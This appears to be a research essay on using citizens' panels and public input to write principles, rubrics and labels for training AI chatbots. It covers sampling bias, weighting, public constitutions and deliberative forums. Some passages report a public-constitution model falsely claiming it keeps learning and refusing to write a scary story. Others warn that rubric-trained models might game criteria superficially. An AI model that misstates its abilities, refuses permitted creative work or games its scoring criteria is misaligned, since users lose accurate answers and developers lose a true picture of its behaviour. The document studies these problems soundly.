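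The program assumes that people drop out independently, but a rail strike could easily make several drop out together. If the program only counts whether every quota is met, small errors in the estimated chances of dropping out can lead to very poor choices. It is much more robust to these errors when it measures how far the panel is from its quotas.

A replacement may also fit the same quotas as the person who dropped out but hold different views. If a young renter drops out because she can't refuse a shift, the young renter who replaces her probably has a more flexible job.

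### Paying members more

The three Belgian panels covered travel, food and childcare but paid nothing for members' time, so their 3% acceptance rate may understate what organisers can achieve. Paying members took only 8% of the French climate convention's budget, so doubling their pay would have been affordable. But Spada and Peixoto say that nobody knows how much acceptance would rise with higher pay, or whether higher pay would create new biases.

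If the public is evenly split, and 5% of supporters and 3% of opponents initially accept the invitation, the formula gives three possible outcomes from offering pay.

| Effect of higher pay | Supporters accept | Opponents accept | Supporters in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3% | 62.5% |
| Both rates double | 10% | 6% | 62.5% |
| Both rise by two points | 7% | 5% | 58.3% |
| Mainly attracts supporters | 10% | 4% | 71.4% |

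Pay reduces the bias only if it raises the acceptance rate by a larger proportion in the group that was less willing to come. It could help people who would otherwise lose wages, but it probably won't persuade someone who hates public meetings or expects the company to ignore the panel. Small groups might work better for people who hate meetings, as might a firm promise to respond to each recommendation for those who expect to be ignored.

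Compulsory service wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. American courts can require people to serve on juries, yet Spada and Peixoto cite evidence that jurors still tend to be whiter, older and better educated than the population.

### Weighting votes and labels

Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by counting some answers more than others. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If people who have never used a chatbot make up 20% of the public but only 5 of the 100 members of a panel, each of those 5 gets a weight of 4 and everyone else gets about 0.84.

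Large weights make the result less precise. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which comes to about 68 in this example. Five people now determine a fifth of the result, so it would change noticeably if one of them had stayed at home.

Weights, like quotas, assume that people who took part think like others in their group who didn't. Weights also can't add an argument that was missing from the discussion. If only one person in the room has never used a chatbot, counting her vote four times at the end doesn't give her more time to speak.

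Members of an assembly expect their votes to count equally. Spada and Peixoto think weighting votes would require a fundamental change in what people consider legitimate. They point to Brazil, where some cities' participatory budgets gave extra weight to the preferences of groups that governments had traditionally neglected, but such systems are now disappearing.

The people who supply training data have never had equal influence on the model. Someone who labels 3,000 pairs of answers has more influence on a reward model than someone who labels 30. Developers also decide which examples to keep and how often to use them. Huang and colleagues, for example, merged similar statements from the public so that an idea wouldn't gain influence just because several people had submitted it.

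Adding weights to the training of a reward model is simple. Training normally minimises the sum of −log P over all labels, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. With weights, it minimises the sum of −w log P, where w is the label's weight.

If 62.5% of labels favour writing the daughter's letter, a reward model trained on them without weights learns a score gap of about 0.5 between the two answers. Weighting supporters by 0.8 and opponents by 1.33 reduces the gap to zero, which is correct for an evenly split public. But a developer that knew how the public was split wouldn't need the weights. In practice, developers would have to weight by traits measured in a large survey, such as age or trust in AI, and hope that these explain the difference in opinion.

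Weighting a panel's votes for training could still reverse a close decision. If members choose an answer by 52 to 48 and the weights turn this into a narrow defeat, the developer has overruled the people it invited to decide. It would be safer to leave the panel's collective decisions unweighted, apply weights only to members' private questionnaires, and publish both sets of results.

### Which public the panel stands for

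Quotas and weights need a target population, and a panel that matches the British population perfectly may tell a developer little about what users in Kenya or Japan want. Huang and colleagues argue that anyone collecting public input should state which public they mean, to avoid implying that the results apply to everyone. Their own target was American adults, but they couldn't balance the sample by race because the survey company's system didn't offer it as a category.

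They screened out people who hadn't read news about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends. Pilots without this filter had data quality problems, even after they tried to teach participants about the subject. They didn't expect the filter to bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023.

That figure could also be a concern, because the other 42% hadn't. Excluding a group causes an error equal to its share of the population multiplied by the difference in opinion between the people included and those excluded. For example, the filter might remove 42% of adults, and 60% of the people who passed it but only 40% of those who didn't might want the chatbot to write the letter. The survey would then show 60% support when the true figure was 51.6%. Weighting the people who passed couldn't correct this without information about the others.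 A minipublic has less need for such a filter, because its members spend the first days learning about the subject.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise required participants in all 19 countries to be able to read English, although they could explain their choices in their native language. OpenAI acknowledges that this and other criteria introduced selection bias. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 participants each, fewer than the median minipublic. Weights could reduce the American share, but they couldn't add people who don't read English or who live in countries where nobody took part.

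Recruiting worldwide will probably make self-selection worse. Ballangé's *Addressing Self-Exclusion in Upscaled Mini-Publics* (2025), a study of the European Citizens' Panels of 2021–2022, argues that inequalities of education, gender and social background often grow when minipublics become regional or transnational, especially if the subject is complex or unfamiliar. AI is both complex and unfamiliar to many people. Most of the teams that OpenAI funded also had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor access to digital technology.

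A developer also has to decide how to divide a worldwide panel between countries. If it allocated 100 seats by population, each would represent roughly 80 million people, so Germany would have one member and most countries none. Allocating seats by number of users would favour countries where the chatbot is already popular and leave out people like the mother, who don't use it but whose relatives do.

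## Using a panel's conclusions as principles instead of labels

A panel can decide at most a few hundred individual requests in its discussion time. If it instead agrees on a few dozen sentences about how a chatbot should behave, a language model can apply those sentences to as many requests as the developer likes. At the prices assumed earlier, a £520,000 panel plus a million model labels at 1.4p each would cost £534,000, or about 53p per label, slightly less than a crowdworker's 60p. With ten million labels, the cost would fall below 7p each.

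The panel influences those labels only through the wording of its principles, which a model has to interpret for each request. Most of the problems with this approach come from that interpretation.

### How a model learns from a constitution

In Anthropic's original version of constitutional training, which Huang and colleagues followed, the process goes like this:

1. Developers take a model that already follows instructions and give it prompts that are likely to draw harmful answers.
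2. The model criticises its own answer in light of a principle from the constitution and then rewrites it. For the contested will, a first draft might warn the mother that time is running out. A rewrite under "Choose the response that is most respectful" might drop that line.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model writes two answers to each of a large number of prompts. A model acting as judge receives the prompt, both answers and one principle drawn at random, and picks the answer that fits the principle better.
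5. Developers train a reward model on these picks, and its scores steer reinforcement learning just as they would with human labels.

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version in *C3AI*, training directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without the rewriting or the reward model. Other researchers simplify further by putting the principles in the prompt and doing no training.

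A constitution doesn't necessarily replace all the human labels. Huang and colleagues used principles to teach their models to avoid harm, but they still used human preference data to teach helpfulness. Developers would probably also use a panel's principles alongside a large collection of ordinary labels.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Huang and colleagues (2024) described what they believed was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. They started with the participants' 1,127 statements and removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, which left 275. They ranked these by a score that multiplies the agreement rates of different opinion groups, so that a statement one group dislikes can't rank highly. Then they worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, which they wrote up as 75 principles.

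Huang and colleagues chose the cutoff of 95 because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 ideas at the time, not because of the votes. They wanted the public version to be about as long so that they could compare the two and reduce the risk of training going wrong.

If all 38,252 votes fell on the 275 remaining statements, each statement received an average of about 139, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points when opinion is evenly split. The votes were probably spread unevenly, because people couldn't vote on statements that nobody had submitted yet.

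This imprecision matters more because statements had to reach a cutoff score of 0.723 to be included. Participants fell into two opinion groups, with about a third of them in the smaller group, and a statement reached the cutoff if about 85% of each group agreed with it. With roughly 90 votes from one group and 50 from the other, chance could move such a score by about 0.1 in either direction. The median score was 0.70, so chance probably decided whether many statements got in, and another thousand Americans would probably have produced a somewhat different constitution.

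About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two models scored nearly the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information, the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, including disability. Because the researchers trained only one model per constitution, it is hard to know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

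The results from human raters are harder to interpret. On a measure of harm, the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, but the paper calls this measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in the results table, so it isn't clear which model did better. Either way, the gap was small, since a 22-point lead means that raters would pick one model over the other about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues also concluded that people found little difference between the models.

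The public model's answers to opinion polls were two to three points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People with strong political views may still want a chatbot to stay out of politics, so a developer shouldn't judge a public constitution by whether the model shares the public's opinions.

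### Using public input to revise an existing constitution

In a 2025 exercise, OpenAI compared its existing Model Spec with participants' preferences. Participants ranked answers to prompts without reading the Model Spec. A reasoning model, the "Model Spec Ranker", then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

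The 80% figure depends on how the ranker interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI gives the example of a sentence saying that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which could lead to quite different rankings. The ranker had also been trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like. Running it again without the Model Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the document.

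OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording, and kept the drafts that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. For instance, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher couldn't read everything if there were many more participants.

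OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that individual prompts couldn't reveal. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One adopted change clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content, although many participants supported it. It was reasonable to worry about tailored content, since a person judging one campaign message has no reason to consider what happens when a chatbot writes a million of them, each for a different voter. A panel that had heard from an expert on political persuasion could have considered that risk itself, but these participants only gave their preferences, and OpenAI's staff deliberated over them.

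OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It says finding out would require going back to ask people about both the new wording and its effects on the model.

### Rubrics

A rubric is more specific than a principle because it lists what a good answer to one prompt should do. It is also more reusable than a label because a model can use it to score any answer to that prompt, including answers written after the rubric was.

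The compromise a panel might reach on the mother's will could become a rubric with three criteria: help the user say honestly how she feels, leave out guilt and urgency, and suggest that the mother consult her own lawyer. Answer A, the persuasive letter, meets only the first. Answer B, which declines and suggests a family conversation with a solicitor present, arguably meets the other two. An answer that follows the compromise meets all three, so it scores highest even though neither A nor B took that approach.

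CoVal is a collection of such rubrics, with 986 prompts, about 15,000 criteria and an average of 16.7 contributors per prompt. Participants rated six prepared criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add and rate their own. Nobody else rated the criteria that participants added, so some of them rest on one person's opinion.

To allow for this, Hitzig and colleagues multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 raters counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single rater. An answer's score is the sum of these weighted ratings for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable score. For the shortened version, which has at most four criteria per prompt, the score is the share of criteria the answer meets.

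The researchers then tested the scores on 140 of the prompts, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. Each person ranked three answers to a prompt: the original crowd's favourite, a rewrite based on the rubric, and a rewrite meant only to be helpful and clear. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The full scores put about 75% of pairs in the same order as the participants' average ranking for each prompt.

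The gap between these two figures is expected when people disagree. No single score can match both a person who wants a blunt answer and one who wants a gentle answer, but averaging cancels much of this individual variation. The shortened rubrics did as well as the full ones, which is encouraging for panels because a group can agree on four criteria much faster than on fifteen.

Suppose a panel of 100 has 15 hours of discussion, and each of its ten groups needs an hour to write a rubric. The panel would produce 150 rubrics, at about £3,500 each if it cost £520,000. Covering all 986 of CoVal's prompts would take seven such panels. That is expensive, but each rubric could be used to score thousands of answers during training.

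Hitzig and colleagues warn that models trained on rubric scores might learn to write long answers that meet every criterion superficially. A model trained on the rubric for the will could add a sentence about lawyers without changing the pressure in the rest of the letter. Rubrics also don't solve the coverage problem, because someone still has to decide what a rubric about a will implies for a request about a loan from a grandparent.

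### Dividing the work with experts

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) argues that asking the public to judge a model's answers mixes what people want to happen with what they predict an answer will cause. In the paper's example, Alice judges how a chatbot replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she has no medical training, so she may vote against her own aim by choosing the more dangerous answer. Two people with the same aim can also appear to disagree because they make different predictions.

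Konya and colleagues therefore asked the public for aims and let experts write the rules. They tried this for three types of conversation about mental health, ranging from general information to high-risk situations:

1. About 300 Americans discussed what they wanted from a chatbot on an online platform. GPT-4 turned widely supported statements into draft aims.
2. Seven mental health experts improved the drafts in two hours of workshops.
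3. Another 300 or so Americans voted on the results. An aim needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic and political segment.
4. The experts wrote between 9 and 27 rules for each type of conversation, and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each aim.

Public support for the final sets of aims was between 96% and 98%. A similar earlier process, which asked people to approve a policy for the chatbot's behaviour, reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that separating aims from rules made agreement easier.

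To score an answer, a language model rates how well it follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it). The final score is a weighted average,

Σ(w × s) / Σw,

where s is the rating for a rule and w is the share of experts who thought the rule would help the aims minus the share who thought it would hurt. If an answer follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.3, it scores (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.9, or about 0.33. On 65 test answers, these scores had a correlation of 0.84 with experts' own ratings of how well the answers served the aims. This is a good result on a small sample, but it shows that the rules reproduce expert judgment, not that the public would like the answers.

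Having the public approve broad aims and experts write the rules works best when the disagreement is about facts. Almost everyone would agree that a dying woman should be free to decide who inherits her house, and a hospice nurse could say what kind of letter would distress her. But how much distress her daughter may cause to correct what the daughter sees as an injustice is a value judgment, and under this division the experts will have to make it. A panel would be better placed than a survey to deal with this, because its members could work on the rules with the experts and notice value judgments in them.

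Frazier (2026) proposes the reverse arrangement in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, with the panel choosing among principles that others have written. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose three constitutions from a pool written by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to qualify for certain federal contracts, but could otherwise ignore them. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would evaluate how models trained on each constitution perform.

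Choosing between complete documents avoids some of the problems in Huang and colleagues' exercise. Nobody has to merge a thousand statements, and each constitution's drafters can settle its internal conflicts before the council sees it. Members could also look at how a model behaves before choosing the constitution behind it. But they would depend heavily on what companies and research groups chose to submit. If every submission required the chatbot to write the daughter's letter, a council that wanted it to decline would have to wait for another submission or an amendment. Frazier allows later councils to amend constitutions, which would give members more influence than selection alone.

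### Editing and vague wording

Huang and colleagues' staff made many small decisions in turning the public's statements into principles for training the model, even though they tried to change as little as possible. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass". The staff first expanded this into a rule that the AI should never sexually harass users. They then reworded it as an instruction for the judge to pick the answer "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaced an outright ban with a comparison between two answers, based on how users would see them rather than on what the chatbot does.

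The staff also removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because a chatbot couldn't do that, which seemed a purely technical reason at the time. An agent with access to someone's email could report such activity, so removing the statement now would exclude a serious question about values.

A panel could reduce this problem by drafting the final text itself, or at least by voting on the exact wording that the judge model will receive. But wording that is faithful to what people wrote can still be vague. Konya and colleagues single out a principle from the public constitution, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". In constitutional training, which qualities count as good then depends on the model.

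The public constitution also contained the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Probably few of the people who voted against scary AI wanted to stop it from writing scary fiction.

Another principle favoured answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it was continuously learning and that more data made it smarter. The other model correctly answered that it didn't learn from its conversations. The public constitution's several principles about honesty didn't prevent the public model's false answer.

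More specific principles would help with some of these cases. According to Kyrychenko and colleagues, earlier research found that a few general principles about the good of humanity can make a model fairly harmless, but specific ones are better for controlling details. Each specific principle covers fewer situations, so a panel would need to write more of them.

Examples can also make a principle clearer. OpenAI includes short ones in the Model Spec, usually with a good and a bad answer to a prompt near an important boundary. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant provides it in the good answer but insists on discussing the ethics first in the bad one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares this kind of problem to the work of judges, who clarify a rule by applying it to one case after another. A panel that wanted a less scary chatbot could add that a user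 who asks for a horror story should get one. Adding this example would take a few minutes, but a member would have to think of the case first.

### Conflicts between principles

Huang and colleagues left conflicts between principles to the model. This is less neutral than it sounds, because in constitutional training the judge is given one principle at a time and never weighs two against each other. The balance between conflicting principles depends instead on how often those on each side are drawn.

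Suppose all 75 principles are equally likely to be drawn, and that for the mother's will, 45 favour answer B and 30 favour answer A. B will then win 60% of the training comparisons, and the reward model will learn a score gap of about 0.4, the same gap that six out of ten crowdworkers produced. The gap comes from the number of principles on each side, not from anyone deciding that protecting the mother matters slightly more than helping the daughter.

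That number depends partly on editing. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements, turning a dozen about honesty and accuracy into eight principles and three about people with disabilities into one. With equal weights, honesty then came up about eight times as often as disability. Participants never voted on this ratio, though it may be close to what the public wanted.

Selecting statements for broad agreement also removes the ones that would settle a conflict between values. One excluded statement put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Each would have guided the model in hard cases. The remaining statements support things that nearly everyone likes, such as kindness, honesty and respect for autonomy, but don't specify which should take priority when they conflict.

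A panel has time to decide how to handle conflicts between principles. Its members could write a condition ("respect the user's wishes unless doing so would harm someone vulnerable") or give some principles more authority than others, as the Model Spec does with its hard rules and defaults. A condition is probably better for a small panel, because a full ranking of principles needs more members to be reliable.

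### One mistake in many conversations

A principle can also spread a panel's sampling error widely. Suppose 60% of the public would prefer one version of a principle, and a random panel of 40 has to choose. About 13% of such panels would start without a majority for the more popular version. If the panel's choice then governs a million conversations, there is roughly a 13% chance that all of them will follow the less popular version.

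If 50 separate panels each decided one of 50 different themes, they would probably get six or seven wrong, but almost certainly not all of them. The expected number of mistakes is the same if a single principle covers all 50 themes, but then one wrong decision affects every theme. A single panel that labels many cases falls somewhere in between, because any lean its members share affects all their labels.

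Drawing principles at random limits the effect of a bad one, because it is used in only one comparison in 75. But when few of the other principles are relevant to a request, a bad principle can still determine the result, which is probably what happened with the scary story.

However, a mistake is much easier to find in a principle than in a set of labels. Anyone can read the principle, object to it and propose an amendment. A slight lean towards caution across 450 labels is very hard to notice, and fixing it would mean collecting new labels.

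### Whether models follow their principles

Even a clear, well-chosen principle has no effect if the model doesn't follow it. Huang and colleagues didn't directly measure whether their model followed its principles, but Kyrychenko and colleagues tried to do so with theirs. They trained a small open model (Llama-3-8B) on Anthropic's 58 principles and had it answer 300 requests. For each principle, another copy of Llama-3-8B compared each answer with the one the model gave before this training and picked whichever fitted the principle better.

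On average, the judge preferred the constitutionally trained model 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than chance, but the rate varied widely between principles.

| Principle | How often the trained model won |
|---|---|
| Be less threatening or aggressive | 62.7% |
| Avoid giving medical advice | 62.0% |
| Make fewer assumptions about the user | 60.3% |
| Be friendly | 25.7% |
| Put the good of humanity first | 24.7% |
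| Show ethical awareness without sounding condescending | 23.3% |

Eight of the ten principles that the trained model followed best described something to avoid, while eight of the ten it followed worst described something to aim for. This could be a problem for public constitutions, since more than half of the principles in Huang and colleagues' version were positive. But positive wording did better in another of Kyrychenko and colleagues' tests. When a model used a single principle to choose between two answers, the odds that it would make the same choice as people were 27% higher if the principle was positive.

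The trained model did become safer by other measures. It resisted 58% of attempts to trick it into harmful answers, up from 45% before training. The training clearly had an effect, but it didn't consistently change the behaviour that each principle described. A version trained on only 15 principles resisted 68% of attempts, so a panel that can agree on only 15 may not be at much of a disadvantage.

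Today's largest models may not do as badly, since Llama-3-8B is small and old and its training data came entirely from conversations about harm. The judge may also have misread the abstract principles. OpenAI has reported better results for its own models, though the evaluations were not independent. In February 2025, it reported that its models followed the Model Spec much more closely than its best system from May 2024, but that there was still "significant room for growth". Its 2026 evaluation, which tests as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each, showed further improvement across successive models.

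OpenAI still says its products don't fully reflect the document, because training can lag behind new wording or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Frazier calls constitutions "very effective", which may be true of a chatbot's general character, but a panel that has argued for two days about one condition would need to know whether the model respects that condition.

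### Testing one principle on three requests

The last principle in the public constitution is "Choose the response that most respects human autonomy". It came from a participant's statement that the AI must respect human autonomy, which Huang and colleagues grouped with statements about AI not ruling or controlling people. One reader could take it as an instruction to do what the user asks, and another as an instruction to keep people's decisions free from outside pressure, including the chatbot's.

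| Request | If autonomy means doing what the user asks | If autonomy means keeping decisions free from pressure |
|---|---|---|
| A daughter wants a letter persuading her dying mother to change her will | Write the persuasive letter | Leave out the pressure, or decline |
| A smoker wants daily messages urging him to quit, even if he later says stop | Agree, and keep going | Agree, but stop when he says so |
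| A widow wants the chatbot to choose her care home for her | Pick one | Compare the homes and leave the choice to her |

Both readings are sensible, and they lead to different answers every time. A panel could vote unanimously for the principle without noticing that half its members read it one way and half the other. The judge model would then choose a reading for the panel, possibly a different one for each request.

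The developer could check how well a principle works by returning the cases to the panel. Members would see each request with two answers, but not the model's choice. They would say privately which answer the principle favours and which they want. If most members agree on what the principle implies and the model chose differently, the model has misapplied it and the developer needs to change the training. If the model applied the principle as members understand it, but they dislike the result, the principle needs rewriting. If members can't agree on what it implies, the wording is too vague for people or models to apply consistently.

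In the widow's case, members might say that the principle favours comparing the homes, but that they would want the chatbot to pick one because she is exhausted and has asked for help. They could then amend the principle so that the chatbot chooses when someone clearly asks it to, as long as it explains its reasons.

A developer could have a model apply the principle to thousands of requests under each reading and send the panel mainly the ones where the answers differ. Most requests come out the same under any reading, so choosing all the test cases at random would be wasteful. The panel should still see a few random cases, which might reveal a reading nobody has thought of. If members rewrite the principle, the developer needs new cases to test it, because they will have adjusted the wording to fit the ones they saw.

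A test like this can reveal a badly worded principle, but it is too imprecise to confirm that a principle is well worded. If the model matches the panel's majority on 24 of 30 randomly chosen cases, the match rate is 80%, plus or minus about 14 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 250 cases, which at three minutes each is more than 12 hours of voting. The members would also have to come back after the model had been trained. At Climate Assembly UK's rate of about £80 per member-hour, recalling 100 people for a ten-hour weekend would cost about £80,000.

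## Running larger panels and many panels at once

A developer that can afford more than one ordinary panel could hold one much larger panel, put the same question to several panels that meet separately, or hold a new small panel every few months. These designs reduce different errors, so the best one depends on which error the developer most wants to reduce.

### One large panel

Adding members to a single panel reduces sampling error in the panel's initial views and makes it more likely that at least one member holds a rare view. If organisers assign members to small groups at random, the effects of unusual conversations in individual groups also tend to cancel out.

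Anything that sways the whole panel, such as a persuasive witness, does not cancel out.

Facilitation is a large part of the extra cost. At the French end-of-life convention's ratio of facilitators to members, a panel of 1,000 would need 108 facilitators. Spada and Peixoto put the usual number for a panel that size in the hundreds. They also expect that groups on such a large panel would have to learn about each other's ideas mostly from written material, which takes time and energy to read.

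### Several independent panels

If each panel has its own members, witnesses and discussions, a domineering member or a brilliant lawyer can sway only one of them. Averaging the results of K panels with N members in total gives a margin at an even split of

1.96 × √(g²/K + 0.25/N),

where g is the standard deviation of group effects between whole panels. Adding members reduces only the second term, while adding panels reduces the first.

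The drawback is that every panel needs its own organisers and witnesses. Suppose a panel costs £100,000 to run, plus £2,000 per member, and g is five points, the same guess as before. The table shows what £1 million would buy.

| Design | Total members | Margin at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 panel of 450 | 450 | 10.8 points |
| 2 panels of 200 | 400 | 8.5 points |
| 4 panels of 75 | 300 | 7.5 points |
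| 5 panels of 50 | 250 | 7.6 points |

Four panels of 75 are more precise than one panel of 450, with a third fewer people. In general, the most precise result for a given budget comes from panels of about

n = √(0.25F / (g²c))

members, where F is the fixed cost of a panel and c is the cost per member. That is 71 people here, or 35 if g is ten points.

Nobody knows the value of g. Running several panels is the obvious way to estimate it, but with only four, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the spread between their results.

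Averaging across panels also doesn't help if every panel lacks the same kind of person. Spada and Peixoto suggest recruiting one large representative sample and then dividing it into panels at random, as researchers do in large trials.

They also report that Lafont and another political theorist, Nadia Urbinati, object to treating deliberation as a procedure that should lead any representative group to the same decision on average, because people's political differences then start to look like noise. If two panels want a chatbot to write the daughter's letter and two want it to decline, their average may be close to 50%, which hides that each panel reached a clear answer. A developer should therefore publish the separate results as well as the average.

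### Combining what the panels decide

Combining results is easy when every panel ranks the same options. Suppose three panels rank three ways of answering the daughter, with 1 as the best.

| Option | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help her say honestly how she feels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Decline | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Write the persuasive letter | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.7 |

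The developer can average the ranks and choose the honest letter. Votes between two answers are even simpler to combine, because the developer only needs to add them.

Combining results from many panels is much harder if each panel writes its own options. One panel might propose leaving out guilt, another not taking advantage of the mother's illness, and a third bringing in a mediator. Nobody has ranked all three, and it isn't clear whether the first two are different.

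Having every group consider every idea quickly becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. Spada and Peixoto give the example of 100 groups of ten people, in which each group proposes one idea and every group discusses all 100, making 10,000 discussions. At five minutes per idea, this would take each group more than eight hours. At Climate Assembly UK's rate of about £80 per member-hour, the total cost for all 100 groups would be about £670,000. With 200 groups, each would need twice as long, and the number of discussions would quadruple.

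The organisers could send each idea to only five groups, which would reduce the work to 25 minutes per group. But then only 50 people would judge each idea, and the margin of error would be at least 14 points at an even split. No one would compare most of the ideas with each other.

Another solution is to have some panels write proposals, merge the similar ones, and ask new panels to vote on the merged list. The votes would be independent and easy to average, but whoever merged the proposals would have a lot of influence, as the staff did in Huang and colleagues' exercise. Parallel panels are therefore better suited in AI training to choosing between answers, or wordings of a principle, than to writing a constitution from scratch.

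### Small panels repeated over time

Brussels and Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, have permanent systems that draw a new small group of residents every year. If each group had 40 members, combining ten years of panels would give a sample of 400 people and reduce the margin of error from 15 points to 5. But this works only if the panels answer the same question and public opinion stays the same, and neither is likely with AI. Spada and Peixoto think a better justification for repeated panels might be that everyone has an equal chance of serving over time.

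Repeating panels is more useful for keeping judgments up to date. A developer that held a panel every three months could ask about new products while people were still using them. But it would have to pay for recruitment and briefing each time, and small panels would miss most changes in opinion, because the margin of error on the difference between two random panels of 40 is about 22 points.

Larger samples can detect smaller changes. Meta has run a series of deliberative polls with Stanford, which it calls Community Forums. According to a report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives before deliberation was 49.8% in 2023 and 38.2% in 2025. After deliberation, it was 54.4% in 2023 and 47.2% in 2025.

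With 393 American participants in 2023 and 319 in 2025, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, ignoring weights and group effects. The fall of 11.6 points before deliberation is therefore probably real, but the fall of 7.2 points afterwards could be chance. The forums also covered different subjects, chatbots in 2023 and wearable devices in 2025. Even so, a company relying on its 2023 results could easily have been too optimistic about what Americans thought in 2025.

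### Stanford's platform and Meta's forums

Meta could hold forums of this size partly because software did the work of facilitators. At the French convention's ratio of facilitators to participants, the 2023 forum would have needed 167 human facilitators. On the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, participants talk by video in small groups. The software manages the speaking queue, prompts quiet people to talk, intervenes if someone is rude, and moves the group through the agenda. Near the end, it helps the group choose questions for the experts, who answer them in a session for all participants.

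Meta's list of its *community forums* covers the first three events in the table, and Stanford's 2026 report covers the last.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 32 | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | AI chatbots | 4 | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | 5 | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI wearables | 1 | 319 |

Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) describes the company's forums as a complement to advice from experts and other stakeholders. Meta also took part in the industry-wide forum on AI agents. Sharing a forum could make it much cheaper for each company, although none could then devote the whole agenda to its own product.

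At the 2023 forum that Goyal and colleagues analysed, participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals, including ones on whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the forum as four independent deliberations because organisers recruited separately in each country. Comparing their results can't establish how much group effects vary, though, because the four countries may simply have different opinions.

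The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in all four countries. Stanford had a control group of 1,108 people fill in both surveys without deliberating, to check how much of a change like this comes from the discussions.

The control group did not perfectly match the participants. YouGov, a polling company, interviewed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in taking part. It assigned 3,974 to the forum and 1,502 to the control group. Only 39% of the people invited to the forum took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. Giving up a weekend takes more commitment than filling in a questionnaire, so the participants were probably keener on the subject than the controls. Chang and colleagues weighted both groups by traits such as age and education, but this can't correct for enthusiasm.

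The 2025 forum produced some larger changes. Opposition to AI glasses that would always process their surroundings and automatically choose what to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. Support fell only from 18.2% to 16.0%, so most of the net increase in opposition came from people who previously had no opinion or were in the middle. This shift is useful to a developer because an initial "don't know" gives little guidance on what a product should do.

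### The Habermas Machine

The Stanford platform manages a conversation but leaves the arguments to people. Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind had a language model write the text that a group might agree on. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The experiment, which Sharoff reviews in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), took place in April and May 2023 and involved 5,734 people in the UK.

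1. Participants wrote down their opinions and arguments about a divisive subject, such as immigration or universal childcare.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla, an existing language model, used them to write a statement for the group.
3. Participants criticised the statement.
4. The model revised it, including points from people in the minority.
5. Participants judged the model's statements against statements by human mediators.

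The participants preferred the model's statements and rated them higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness. Their views also converged more than in discussions without a mediator.

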